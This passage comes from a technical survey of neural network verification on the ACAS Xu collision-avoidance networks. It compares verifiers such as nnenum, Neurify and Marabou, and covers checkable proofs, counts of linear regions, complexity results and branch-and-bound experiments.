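| Early bounds for the whole layer | 152 | 58 | 129 |
| Zonotope contraction by linear programming | 157 | 103 | 65 |
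| Simple zonotope contraction | 166 | 58 | 50 |
| Simple contraction on 12 threads | 180 | 12 | 10 |

NNV's approach is close to breadth-first search, which takes all sets through one layer before starting on the next. Depth-first search follows one path to the output before returning to the others. A proof has to cover every path in either order, so depth-first search hardly speeds up proofs. But it can find a violation early, and all 34 additional instances it solved have counterexamples.

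The first depth-first version made two copies of the set, constrained the ReLU's input to be positive in one and negative in the other, and used two linear programs to check whether each copy was empty. Computing the input's minimum and maximum instead also takes two linear programs, but it avoids the copying.

nnenum can carry one actual input along with each set. In the example above, x = 5 and y = 3 give x − y = 2, so the second ReLU can be active. nnenum then only has to compute the smallest value of x − y, which halves the number of linear programs.

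A **zonotope** is the image of a box under a linear map, in effect a star set whose only conditions are separate limits on each variable. Its extremes can be computed with simple sums. nnenum keeps a zonotope that encloses the star set, and if the zonotope lies wholly on one side of zero, nnenum doesn't need to solve a linear program. When a split adds a condition such as x ≤ y, the zonotope doesn't include it and becomes too large. That may be why the zonotope cut the time on property 3, which covers a small region, by nearly a third but barely helped on property 1, where the region is wide and there are many splits.

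nnenum can compute bounds for every ReLU in a layer at once instead of waiting until it reaches each one. If a ReLU is always active on a set, it is also always active on every part of that set, so one calculation can replace many later ones. However, nnenum then computes bounds more than once for the ReLUs that do need a split.

**Contraction.** To keep the zonotope close to the star set, nnenum can, after each split, shrink the box the zonotope is built from. In the inactive part of the example, x ≤ y. Since y is at most 5, x is also at most 5, and since x is at least 4, y is also at least 4. The box's area shrinks from 8 to 1. In the active part, the condition x ≥ y does not shrink the box.

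Linear programming finds the smallest possible box because it uses all the conditions in P together, but it requires solving two linear programs for each input, or ten for an ACAS Xu network. The simple version uses only the newest condition and solves no linear programs. Its box is larger, but verification was faster with it. On property 3, contraction by linear programming was even slower than no contraction.

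Running twelve threads on six physical cores made the longer proofs about five times as fast. On instances with counterexamples the effect was erratic, since the threads search different paths at once and one may happen to find a counterexample early. The time for property 2 fell from 94 seconds to 2 on N(2,9) but rose from 2 seconds to 5 on N(3,6).

These measurements are good evidence of each change's effect, because the machine, the instances and the rest of the program stayed the same. They do not show that the changes would matter as much if made in a different order or tested on other networks.

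### The first to finish all 180

Bak and colleagues claim that their method was the first to verify all 180 instances in under ten minutes each on a standard laptop. The slowest instance, property 1 on N(4,6), took 408 seconds. The claim to be first depends on the time limit and the laptop, because Marabou had settled the same 180 instances a year earlier with 64 cores and a longer time limit.

Their comparison with other programs on the laptop, again with ten minutes for each instance, came out as follows:

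| Program | Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 3 | Property 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 180 |
| Neurify | 45 | 38 | 45 | 45 | 173 |
| Marabou | 15 | 24 | 32 | 41 | 112 |
| NNV, exact mode | 0 | 0 | 45 | 45 | 90 |

NNV also has a faster mode that encloses all possible outputs in a single star set without splitting. It settled only 68 instances, and nnenum's exact method was also quick on those.

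Neurify did better on property 1 than the totals suggest. It took about 280 seconds for all 45 networks, while nnenum took about 4,700. Property 1 requires the score of COC to stay below 1,500, and Bak and colleagues note that on N(1,1) it never reaches 1. If both numbers are on the same scale, even very loose bounds prove the property. Such a margin doesn't make nnenum faster, because it follows every path however far the outputs are from a violation. Bak and colleagues also note that the property is odd, since the choice of advisory depends on how the scores compare, not on their absolute size.

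Excluding property 1, nnenum was ahead on most instances that took more than about two seconds. Neurify usually won on easier ones, partly because nnenum takes 0.6 seconds to start Python.

### What such a comparison cannot settle

Running times on property 9 depended heavily on the quality of the program. nnenum took 88 seconds, Neurify 393 and NNV 12,576. nnenum and NNV both enumerate paths, and they explored exactly the same number, yet nnenum was more than four times faster than Neurify, which uses approximation, while NNV was 32 times slower. We can therefore infer little about a method from its time on ACAS Xu unless the implementation has been thoroughly optimized.

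Bak and colleagues tuned nnenum, but not the other programs, on the same 180 instances that they used for the comparison, and they acknowledge a risk of overfitting. They took Marabou's settings from its developers' paper, but those developers had used them with four cores, not 12 workers. ERAN, another verifier, could handle only property 9, for which it had a built-in instruction to split the input region into 6,300 parts. Its time of 318 seconds excludes any time its developers spent finding that number of parts.

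Some of the differences put nnenum at a disadvantage. It used GLPK, while some rivals used Gurobi, which is probably faster. But nnenum did not account for rounding errors, whereas Neurify rounds its bounds outwards, so their results did not carry the same guarantee.

A developer's own trial can show convincingly that a program can solve an instance, but not how the programs would rank if each team had tuned its own for the same machine and time limit, or whether that ranking would hold for other networks. Bak and colleagues thought the ACAS Xu networks were fairly typical of those used for control, but they considered path enumeration the wrong approach for large image networks, where the number of paths grows too quickly.

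### Property 7 and other disputed answers

In 2018, ReluVal became the first program to settle property 7, which Reluplex had left unsettled in 2017. N(1,9) violates the property because it can advise a strong turn even when the aircraft will stay vertically separated for 100 seconds. In tests by Bak and colleagues, Neurify found the violation in 804 seconds and nnenum found it in 5,948 seconds. Marabou and NNV did not settle the property.

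Bak and colleagues say that nnenum explored hundreds of millions of paths before it found a violation. At the speed it reached on property 9, it would have explored only about 23 million in that time, so either these paths were much faster to explore or the estimate is too high. On property 8, by contrast, nnenum found a violation in 0.7 seconds, while Neurify took 64 seconds and Reluplex took 11 hours.

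nnenum's results also help show which of Reluplex's counterexamples for property 2 were false. Wang and colleagues had said that both N(4,2) and N(5,3) satisfy the property. nnenum also proved it for N(4,2) but found a counterexample for N(5,3). On the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues had tested, nnenum produced two proofs and 34 counterexamples, compared with Reluplex's one proof and 35 counterexamples in 2017. The difference is consistent with Reluplex having reported one false counterexample, on N(4,2).

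Bak and colleagues treat the agreement between the four programs as a check on their correctness. This check is useful but does not cover every instance. On six networks, including N(4,2) and N(5,3), only nnenum settled property 2 within ten minutes. Four of those six answers are counterexamples, which are easy to confirm, but the other two are proofs that the other programs did not confirm.

### Approximation returns to nnenum

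A second paper, *nnenum* (2021), describes a version that, like Neurify, starts with an approximation and splits on ReLUs only if the approximation is too loose to prove the property.

Adding approximation alone made nnenum slower, because the errors cascade. Suppose another ReLU in the small network above receives f − 7.8. The exact minimum of f is 8, so this ReLU is always active. But Neurify's lower bound on f is about 7.67, which makes the ReLU look undecided. A program that relies on this bound has to approximate the ReLU, and the extra error makes more ReLUs look undecided in later layers. The 2021 version therefore needed its own series of optimizations. The paper reports that nnenum outperformed every other program on ACAS Xu in the first verification competition, in 2020, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

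### Proofs that another program can check

Checkable proofs guard against both rounding errors and bugs in a verifier. Katz and colleagues left them to future work in 2017. A version of Marabou has produced them since 2022, and its developers test it on the ACAS Xu networks.

The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 2, is small enough to show what such a proof contains. Suppose Marabou has to prove that y never reaches 2.5. Write b₁ and b₂ for the inputs to the two ReLUs and f₁ and f₂ for their outputs. The starting ranges allow f₁ to be at most 2 and f₂ at most 1. A violation needs y ≥ 2.5, and it has to satisfy the equation

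f₁ + f₂ − y = 0

With the starting ranges, the left side can be as large as 2 + 1 − 2.5 = 0.5, so there is no contradiction yet. Marabou splits on the first ReLU:

- If it is active, b₁ is at least 0. Since b₂ = −b₁, b₂ is at most 0, and the second ReLU must return zero. The left side is then at most 2 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5, so it cannot equal 0.
- If it is inactive, f₁ is 0. The left side is at most 0 + 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, which is also a contradiction.

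The proof is a tree that records the split and why each branch fails. In a larger network, a contradiction usually needs several equations, each multiplied by some number, and the proof stores these numbers as a vector. Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, guarantees that such a vector exists whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The checker multiplies the equations by these numbers, adds them, inserts the bounds, and confirms that the total is below zero, without relying on how Marabou found the numbers.

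The step that fixed f₂ at zero needs its own proof because it depends on how a ReLU behaves as well as on linear equations. Isac and colleagues call such a step a bound tightening lemma. Marabou derives lemmas throughout its search and stores a vector for each, although many turn out to be useless. On ACAS Xu, the average proof contained about 302,000 vectors. An encoding with one equation for each weighted sum and one for each ReLU's extra variable has 605 equations, so writing these vectors out in full at eight bytes per number would take about 1.5 GB.

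### Making the proofs smaller

Isac and colleagues compared three ways of removing unnecessary lemmas. The simplest, dependency analysis, works backwards from each contradiction. It marks the lemmas that supplied the bounds, then the lemmas those depend on, and deletes the rest.

The other two methods also remove lemmas that a proof uses but does not need. In the active branch above, the lemma lowers the total from 0.5 to −0.5, so the proof depends on it. If the task were to prove that y never reaches 3.5, the total would be −0.5 even without the lemma. That is already below zero, so the lemma could be removed. The first method, minimization, starts with the lemmas that contribute least to a contradiction. The second, global minimization, starts with those that depend on the most other lemmas, in the hope that those other lemmas will become unnecessary too.

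The team ran each method on the 180 instances, using a single processor with 16 GB of memory and a five-hour limit. The first three columns of results are averages over the instances that every method solved. Proof sizes and checking times cover 82 proofs, and running times also include 39 counterexamples.

| Method | Vectors per proof | Running time (s) | Checking time (s) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Out of time | Out of memory |
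|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reduction | 302,021 | 266 | 66.4 | 82 | 41 | 0 | 57 |
| Dependency analysis | 59,231 | 300 | 8.7 | 107 | 44 | 29 | 0 |
| Minimization | 52,890 | 295 | 7.8 | 104 | 44 | 21 | 11 |
| Global minimization | 53,145 | 288 | 8.2 | 96 | 44 | 20 | 20 |

Dependency analysis alone removed 80% of the vectors. The more elaborate methods removed only slightly more, about 82%, and settled fewer instances. The main gain was in memory use. Marabou ran out of memory on 57 instances without any reduction, but on none with dependency analysis. The average savings cover only the easier part of the benchmark because they exclude the 25 additional proofs that dependency analysis made possible.

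According to nnenum's results, 135 of the 180 instances have no counterexample, so even the best method left 28 proofs unfinished after five hours on one processor. nnenum had settled every instance within seven minutes on six cores. Differences in hardware and algorithms explain part of that gap, but proof production also rules out some of the fastest techniques, because Marabou cannot yet produce proofs for the approximations that many newer verifiers rely on.

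This limitation is why such small networks are still useful for this purpose. Isac and colleagues included every competition benchmark that the proof-producing Marabou could reasonably handle, and ACAS Xu was among the larger ones. Its instances need long searches, which produce large proofs, but many of the searches still finish.

On one instance, Marabou either ran out of memory or produced a proof that failed the check, and its developers suspect numerical instability. A verifier that doesn't produce proofs might have reported that answer as correct. Even a proof that passes the check applies to an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers, while the software on an aircraft would round its results.

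## What the mathematics says about five inputs and 300 ReLUs

The 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive states, but nnenum encountered only 484,555 of them when it checked property 2 on N(4,2). Much of this gap comes from the network having only five inputs, which limits how many combinations can occur and also keeps input splitting computationally feasible.

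### Counting linear pieces

A ReLU in the first hidden layer switches between inactive and active where a weighted sum of the inputs, plus a constant, equals zero. These points form a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane, the flat equivalent in higher dimensions, if there are five. The layer's hyperplanes cut the input space into pieces. No ReLU in the layer changes state within a piece, so the layer computes a single linear formula there.

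Three ReLUs have 2³ = 8 on-off patterns, but three lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces. The first line makes two pieces, and the second brings the total to four. The third line crosses each of the others at one point, so they divide it into three segments. Each segment cuts one existing piece in two, which brings the total to seven, so no input produces the eighth pattern.

The argument works in any number of dimensions. A new hyperplane adds as many pieces as the earlier hyperplanes cut it into, which is the same counting problem with one dimension fewer. If R(n, d) is the largest number of pieces that n hyperplanes can make in d dimensions, then

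R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1)

and the solution is

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) attributes this formula to Zaslavsky (1975) and adds that hyperplanes reach the maximum only in general position, which rules out parallel hyperplanes, for example.

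For 50 ReLUs and five inputs, the sum is 1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936. The 50 ReLUs have 2⁵⁰ patterns, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, so at most one pattern in 475 million can occur.

The same count applies to deeper layers. Within one piece of the first layer, all 50 outputs are linear formulas in the original five inputs, so the ReLUs of the second layer also switch along hyperplanes. They can cut that piece into at most 2,369,936 smaller ones. Six layers can therefore produce at most 2,369,936⁶ pieces.

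| Inputs that vary | Most pieces from one layer of 50 ReLUs | Limit for six layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 2 | 1,276 | 4.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 3 | 20,876 | 8.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 | 251,176 | 2.5 × 10³² |
| 5 | 2,369,936 | 1.8 × 10³⁸ |
| 50 or more | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁹⁰ |

With 50 or more inputs, the formula no longer rules out any pattern, and the limit is the full 2³⁰⁰.

### Why real counts are far lower

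A limit of 1.8 × 10³⁸ pieces is still too many for any computer to work through, but trained networks have far fewer. In *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), Xu, Vaughan and colleagues trained a two-input network with one layer of 20 ReLUs. It could have had up to 211 pieces and had 91 in the square they examined. A second network, with layers of 10 and 5 ReLUs, had 41 pieces there, against a limit of 56 × 16 = 896.

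*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (2023) gives exact counts of the pieces for the ACAS Xu networks, computed with star sets in a program called HyPro. The largest count for property 1 is 1,296,311, on N(4,6). This count covers all six layers, yet it is below the limit for a single layer. N(4,6) was also the network on which nnenum took longest to prove property 1. On N(4,2), HyPro and nnenum both give 484,555 pieces.

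One reason for the gap is that a property covers only part of the input space, and many hyperplanes miss that part. *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018) therefore counts only the unstable ReLUs, those that are active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others. If 10 of the 50 ReLUs in each layer were unstable, one layer could make at most 638 pieces, and the limit for six layers would fall from 1.8 × 10³⁸ to about 7 × 10¹⁶.

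Inactive ReLUs also reduce the number of dimensions. If only two of the 50 ReLUs in a layer are active on some piece, the next layer receives just two varying numbers and can cut the piece into at most 1,276 parts. Later layers cannot restore the lost dimensions, which lets *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) tighten the limit.

Finally, a network needs unusual weights to get close to the limit. The function

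t(x) = 2 · max(0, x) − 4 · max(0, x − ½)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it six times in succession takes 12 ReLUs and produces 64 linear pieces, while a single layer of 12 ReLUs can produce only 13. According to *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), networks with such extreme counts are fragile, and a small random change to the weights removes most of the pieces. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) adds that the average count for randomly initialised networks has an upper limit that does not depend on depth. Training changes the weights, so this result makes the low ACAS Xu counts less surprising but does not prove that they had to be low.

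Even an exact piece count can overstate the work, because a verifier may not have to visit every piece. nnenum's original method does, but bound propagation can determine whether a property holds throughout a box containing thousands of pieces in one calculation.

### The cost of input splitting

Cutting each of d inputs into k equal parts produces kᵈ boxes. Halving every input three times gives eight parts per input, so a network with five inputs has 8⁵ = 32,768 boxes, which a program can check quickly. A small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and halving each of them only once produces 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶.

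Smaller boxes help because they reduce the error in the bounds. With plain bound propagation, a weighted sum has a computed range whose width is the sum of the widths of its terms, each multiplied by the size of its weight. A ReLU never makes a range wider. If input i has width wᵢ, the width of the computed output range, and so the error in either bound, is at most

C₁w₁ + C₂w₂ + … + C_d w_d

Here Cᵢ measures the influence of input i. It is the sum, over every path from that input to the output, of the product of the absolute values of the weights along the path. The formula overstates the error, especially for symbolic bounds like ReluVal's, but it shows that halving every width of the box halves the limit on the error.

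To prove a property, a verifier must keep its error smaller than the margin by which the property holds. If the margin were half as large, the verifier might have to halve the range of every input once more, which would multiply the number of boxes by 2⁵ = 32 for five inputs and by 2⁷⁸⁴ for a 784-pixel image.

Splitting the input region into smaller boxes also fixes more ReLUs as active or inactive within each box. A straight line passes through at most 15 of the 64 squares in an eight-by-eight grid. Similarly, if each of the five inputs is divided into k parts, a hyperplane passes through at most k⁵ − (k − 1)⁵ of the k⁵ boxes. A first-layer ReLU is undecided only in the boxes that its hyperplane passes through. These can be as many as 49% of the boxes with eight parts per input, but at most 15% with 32.

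A verifier can cut some inputs more finely than others. Suppose five inputs contribute 16, 2, 1, 1 and 1 to the error bound, for a total of 21. Halving all five makes 32 boxes and reduces the total to 10.5. Cutting only the first input into four parts makes four boxes and reduces the total to 4 + 5 = 9. ReluVal ranks inputs by influence to take advantage of this.

The benefit of splitting input ranges depends on a few inputs causing most of the error. If all 784 pixels of an image contributed equally, halving the ranges of five of them would reduce the total error by only 0.3%. This problem doesn't arise with ACAS Xu, because even in the worst case there are only five inputs to split.

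### Complexity when the number of inputs is fixed

The NP-completeness proof by Katz and colleagues relies on the number of inputs growing with the size of the formula. It turns a 3-SAT formula into a network with one input for each yes-or-no variable, so a formula with 200 variables becomes a network with 200 inputs. A five-input network built this way would represent a formula with five variables, which has only 32 possible assignments, few enough to check by hand.

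The proof also contains a mistake. Network inputs can take fractional values, so Katz and colleagues try to force each input x close to 0 or 1. They do this by requiring

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

to lie between 0 and a very small number ε. But at x = 0.5 the expression equals 0, which meets the requirement. If every input is 0.5, the three conditions in each clause add up to 1.5, and the network treats every clause as satisfied, even when the formula has no solution. One repair is to require x − max(0, 2x − 1) to equal 0, since for x between 0 and 1 this happens only at the two ends. The theorem itself is safe, because other researchers have since proved that verification is this hard.

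Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, ask what happens when the number of inputs is small. They describe an algorithm that lists every linear piece and solves a linear program on each. For a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n ReLUs per layer, its running time is

n^((ℓ − 1)d)

multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the problem. They include the output layer in ℓ, so an ACAS Xu network has ℓ = 7, and the exponent is 6 × 5 = 30.

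For a fixed number of inputs and layers, this limit is a polynomial in n. Theorists usually regard polynomial growth as manageable, but with an exponent of 30, doubling the width of every hidden layer would multiply the limit by 2³⁰, or about a billion.

An algorithm with a running time such as 2ᵈ · n³ would be far better, because d would no longer appear in the exponent of n. Problems with such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable. Froese and colleagues give strong evidence that verification is not one of them, even for networks with a single hidden layer. They start from the problem of finding k nodes in a graph that all connect to one another, one from each of k colour groups. They translate this into a verification problem in which the number of inputs grows only in proportion to k. A fast method for verifying networks with few inputs would therefore also solve the graph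 problem quickly, which most theorists believe is impossible.

They also conclude that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, listing the pieces is essentially the best method in the worst case. The hypothesis, which is unproved but widely used, is that 3-SAT with n variables takes time exponential in n.

Froese and colleagues show that the problem remains NP-hard even with a single input if the number of layers can grow without limit. One possible reason is that each extra layer can double the number of pieces, as in t(x), even when the input is one number. The ACAS Xu networks are favourable in theory because they have few inputs and few layers.

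These results describe how the computation needed for the hardest problems grows as networks change. The ACAS Xu benchmark has a fixed number of inputs and layers, so the results cannot be used to predict the running time of any of its instances, or which of two properties will take longer.

### Why the properties differ in difficulty

The size of the input region is a better guide. In the table below, each width is a percentage of the input's full range. The piece counts come from *Extending Neural Network Verification* and cover 45 networks for property 1 and 42 each for properties 3 and 4.

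| | Property 1 | Property 3 | Property 4 | Property 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, ρ | 7.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 100% |
| Angle to intruder, θ | 100% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 100% |
| Intruder's heading, ψ | 100% | 0.7% | 0 | 100% |
| Ownship speed | 5% | 20% | 18% | 100% |
| Intruder speed | 5% | 20% | 8% | 100% |
| Fewest pieces | 39,835 | 107 | 157 | – |
| Median pieces | 341,669 | 2,113 | 1,522 | – |
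| Most pieces | 1,296,311 | 71,930 | 19,142 | – |

A verifier would have to divide the region of property 1 into about 8,000 boxes to make each one as narrow in both angles as the whole region of property 3. The region of property 1 also contains about 160 times as many linear pieces as that of property 3, going by the medians, which fits Reluplex's much longer proof times for property 1 in 2017.

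The same experiments show how much a narrow input region tightens the bounds. Like NNV, HyPro has a faster mode that uses a single approximate set. This mode proved property 3 on 29 of the 42 networks and property 4 on 32, but did not prove property 1 on any of the 45.

Property 4 fixes the intruder's heading, so only four inputs vary. Halving each of their ranges three times produces 4,096 boxes, instead of the 32,768 needed for five inputs. The theoretical limit on the number of pieces falls by a factor of about 700,000. But the median count is only 28% lower than for property 3, and at least 17 of the 42 networks have more pieces in property 4's region than in property 3's. Removing an input is clearly useful, but it affects the number of pieces in these networks far less than the drop in the limit suggests.

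Property 7's input region has about 5,000 times the volume of property 1's. HyPro's exact method did not finish property 7 in 48 hours. The published results list the network as N(1,1) instead of N(1,9), possibly by mistake.

The number of pieces in a region depends on more than its volume. On N(1,1), the tiny region of property 3 contains 71,930 pieces, while the much larger region of property 1 contains 39,835. On the same network, the region of property 6 is tens of thousands of times larger than that of property 5 but has only about three times as many pieces, 187,775 compared with 59,734. Properties 3 and 5 concern nearby intruders, and properties 1 and 6 concern distant ones. The network probably bends more sharply at close range, where a small change in position can call for a different advisory.

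Training also produces large differences between networks of identical shape. For property 3, the number of pieces ranges from 107 on N(3,7) to 71,930 on N(1,1), a factor of more than 600, although both networks have five inputs and 300 ReLUs and the input region is the same. Any formula based only on the numbers of inputs, layers and ReLUs gives the same result for both networks.

The number of ReLUs is also a poor guide to the number of linear pieces when networks differ in design. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) includes a network with 2,292 ReLUs but only three inputs. That network had 25,312 linear pieces in the region tested, fewer than any ACAS Xu network has for property 1.

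Piece counts don't measure the margin. Properties 1 and 2 have the same input region, so any given network has exactly the same pieces for both. But in the face-lattice experiments, ReluVal took 467 seconds for property 1 on all 45 networks and 28,019 seconds for property 2, 60 times as long. The likely reason is property 1's wide margin, which also helped Neurify beat nnenum on that property.

By contrast, the face-lattice method, which computes every piece, took 31,312 seconds for property 1 and then only 255 seconds for property 2, because it could reuse the pieces it had already computed.

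## Experiments that change the network size and the number of inputs

Trials on the ACAS Xu networks alone cannot show how adding inputs or ReLUs affects verification. Bunel and colleagues ran the same programs on ACAS Xu and on small networks whose dimensions they changed one at a time. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) extended the comparison to image-classification networks with up to 4,804 ReLUs.

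### One scheme for all the programs

Branch and bound is a general method for finding the minimum of a function. To use it for verification, the team adds layers to the network until it has a single output, which is positive exactly when the property holds. The property is then true if the smallest possible output is above zero. The search works as follows:

1. Take the subproblem that currently has the lowest lower bound.
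2. Split it in two, by cutting an input range or by fixing a ReLU as active or inactive.
3. For each part, compute a lower bound on the output, and run the network on some actual inputs from that part.
4. If one of those inputs gives a negative output, return it as a counterexample.
5. If a part's lower bound is above zero, discard that part. Otherwise, return it to the list.

The property holds once the list is empty. Reluplex, Planet, ReluVal and Neurify all fit this description. They differ in which subproblem they take next, how they split it and how they compute the bounds.

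An example from the paper shows how much the bounds matter. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between −2 and 2, and the output is

y = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

The property is that y stays above −5. It holds, because y equals −|x₁ + x₂| and never falls below −4. Reluplex's relaxation only requires each ReLU's output to be at least zero, at least its input and at most its upper limit, which is 4 here. Both outputs could then be 4 at once and y could be −8, so Reluplex has to search further. Planet also keeps each output below the same upper line that Neurify uses, which here is (z + 4)/2 for a ReLU with input z. The two ReLUs have opposite inputs, so their outputs add up to at most 4, and Planet proves the property without a split. (The paper gives Planet's lower bound as −3, which cannot be right, since x₁ = x₂ = 2 makes y equal −4.)

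### What mattered on ACAS Xu

The team wrote several programs of its own, so that it could change one choice at a time:

| Program | Splits on | Choice of split | Bounds inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaB | Inputs | The widest input | Recomputed by linear programming after each split |
| BaBSB | Inputs | The input with the best estimated gain | As for BaB |
| reluBaB | ReLUs | The first undecided ReLU | As for BaB |
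| BaBSR | ReLUs | The ReLU with the best estimated gain | Quick approximate bounds |
| MIPplanet | Yes-or-no variables in Gurobi | Gurobi's own rules | Planet's bounds |

MIPplanet is a fairer test of Gurobi than the one in 2017, because its encoding uses constants that fit the range of each ReLU. Even so, Reluplex did best among the programs that represented earlier methods. BaBSB, which splits the input domain, settled nearly all the ACAS Xu properties in half the time Reluplex was allowed.

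Input splitting by itself explains little of that lead, because BaB and reluBaB differ mainly in what they split and performed about equally well. Choosing carefully which input to split helped far more, since BaBSB explored about a tenth as many subproblems as BaB. Recomputing the bounds after every split also helped a great deal. reluBaB and Planet both split on ReLUs, but only reluBaB recomputes the bounds this way, and it was much faster.

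Tight bounds take time to compute. On a sample of 20 properties, BaBSB spent an average of 1.81 seconds on each subproblem, while Planet spent 0.0015 seconds. At those rates, BaBSB could examine about 2,000 subproblems in an hour and Planet 2.4 million, yet BaBSB settled more properties.

On the image networks, unlike in the results above, it mattered whether a verifier split inputs or ReLUs, and taking a second or two to compute tighter bounds was not worthwhile.

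### Changing one dimension at a time

To find out what makes a property hard to verify, Bunel and colleagues built a set called PCAMNIST from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Principal component analysis turns each image into a list of numbers, starting with those that capture the most variation between images. A network receives the first few numbers and predicts whether the digit is odd or even. The property states that the score for "odd" exceeds the score for "even" by no more than a set limit, and changing that limit changes the margin by which the property is true or false.

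The basic network has 10 inputs and four layers of 25 ReLUs, and its property is true with a margin of 1,000. Each of the other problems changes one of these values:

| What changes | Values | Total ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 5, 10, 25, 100, 500, 784 | 100 |
| Number of layers | 2 to 7 | 50 to 175 |
| ReLUs per layer | 10, 15, 25, 50, 100 | 40 to 400 |
| Margin | −10,000 to 10,000 | 100 |

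Running times rose with the number of inputs and layer width, and fell as the margin grew. The team drew no conclusion about depth. The curves had similar shapes for almost every program, which suggests that some properties are inherently hard, not just hard for one method. This similarity also means that the PCAMNIST results do not show a number of inputs at which ReLU splitting becomes the better choice.

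In the first version of the study, no program solved more than half of the PCAMNIST problems within two hours. Nearly all of these networks have fewer ReLUs than an ACAS Xu network, so judging by ReLU count alone, one would expect the problems to be easier. Some of the difficulty is deliberate, because several properties are true or false by a very small margin.

The set has only 27 problems, and Bunel and colleagues advise caution in generalising from it. Changing the number of inputs also requires training a new network, which learns a different function, and adding more problems of the same kind would not remove this flaw in the design. The networks with five, ten and 784 inputs classified 87.3%, 96.1% and 98.6% of test digits correctly. ACAS Xu networks of identical shape can differ by a factor of 600 in their number of linear pieces, so one network for each setting is weak evidence about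 the size of any effect. The direction of the effects is more credible, because it agrees with the mathematics of input splitting.

### From five inputs to 784

For the later version, the team used two networks that take whole MNIST images as input, which gives each network 784 inputs. Both have two convolutional layers and were trained to resist small changes in the image. One has 1,226 ReLUs and the other 4,804. Each property requires the predicted digit to stay the same when every pixel changes by up to ε. The team tested 1,200 properties on the smaller network, with ε between 0.11 and 0.14, and 1,000 on the larger one, with ε between 0.14 and 0.175.

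It first ran every program for 100 seconds on the simple properties, meaning those that MIPplanet could settle in that time. Only programs that came close to MIPplanet went on to the full set, with a limit of one hour. The table compares the outcome with the results on ACAS Xu:

| Program | Splits on | ACAS Xu | Simple image properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | Inputs | Best, 98% | Settled some, far behind MIPplanet |
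| reluBaB | ReLUs | Close to BaB | None |
| Reluplex | ReLUs | 79% | None |
| Planet | ReLUs | Well behind reluBaB | None |
| Neurify | ReLUs | Not in this trial | None |
| MIPplanet | Yes-or-no variables | Behind Reluplex | All, by definition |
| BaBSR | ReLUs | Not in this trial | Better than MIPplanet |

The order is almost reversed. The selection favours MIPplanet, which had already passed the test that defined "simple", but this cannot explain why Reluplex settled none of the problems.

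Of the five programs that split on ReLUs, only BaBSR overtook input splitting on these networks. The other four did worse than BaBSB, which splits on inputs. BaBSR's advantage therefore came from choosing the right ReLU to split on and from keeping the computation at each step low.

BaBSB chooses an input by estimating bounds for both halves of every possible cut. That takes 10 estimates on ACAS Xu and 1,568 on an MNIST image. BaBSR can score every undecided ReLU in a single backward pass through the network. Leaving out a term for the ReLU's constant, the score is

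influence on the output × (−ul)/(u − l)

Neurify's ranking leaves out the second factor, which is the error from relaxing a ReLU over its input range. Suppose one ReLU has an influence of 3 and an input between −0.1 and 5, and another has an influence of 1 and an input between −4 and 4. Neurify would split the first, which removes an error of only about 0.3, while BaBSR would split the second, which removes an error of 2.

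reluBaB failed because of the tight bounds that had served it well on ACAS Xu. It solves a linear program for the lower and the upper limit of every ReLU, which can mean 2,452 programs for one subproblem on the smaller image network. A program covering that whole network took 0.17 seconds. At that speed, reluBaB would need almost seven minutes for a single subproblem. The programs for early layers are smaller and faster, but the limit was 100 seconds. BaBSR accepts looser bounds and makes more splits.

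With an hour for each property, BaBSR did best overall on both networks, although MIPplanet was slightly ahead on the hardest properties of the smaller one. Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's estimates become unreliable after many splits. On the larger network, each linear program took several seconds, so the search ended before it had made that many splits. ERAN, which Bak and colleagues could run on only one ACAS Xu property, also beat MIPplanet on the larger network.

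Neurify had little computing time in the comparison with BaBSR. Each program ran on a single core, where 100 seconds amounts to about 12 seconds on eight cores. Even on ACAS Xu, Neurify had needed nearly two minutes on eight cores for an average instance. The trial shows that Neurify's lead on ACAS Xu did not carry over to these networks given equal computing time, but it leaves open whether Neurify could have verified them with more time.

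This comparison does not show which difference between the networks caused the reversal, because the smaller image network has 157 times as many inputs as an ACAS Xu network, four times as many ReLUs, and a different type of layer.

### A case where few inputs do not help

TwinStream, another set of problems from the same study, shows that input splitting can fail even with five inputs. Each network contains two identical copies of a smaller network with random weights. It subtracts one copy's output from the other's and adds a constant of 1, 10 or 100. The result always equals the constant, so the property that the output is positive always holds. The set has 81 problems, with 5, 10 or 25 inputs and at most 250 ReLUs.

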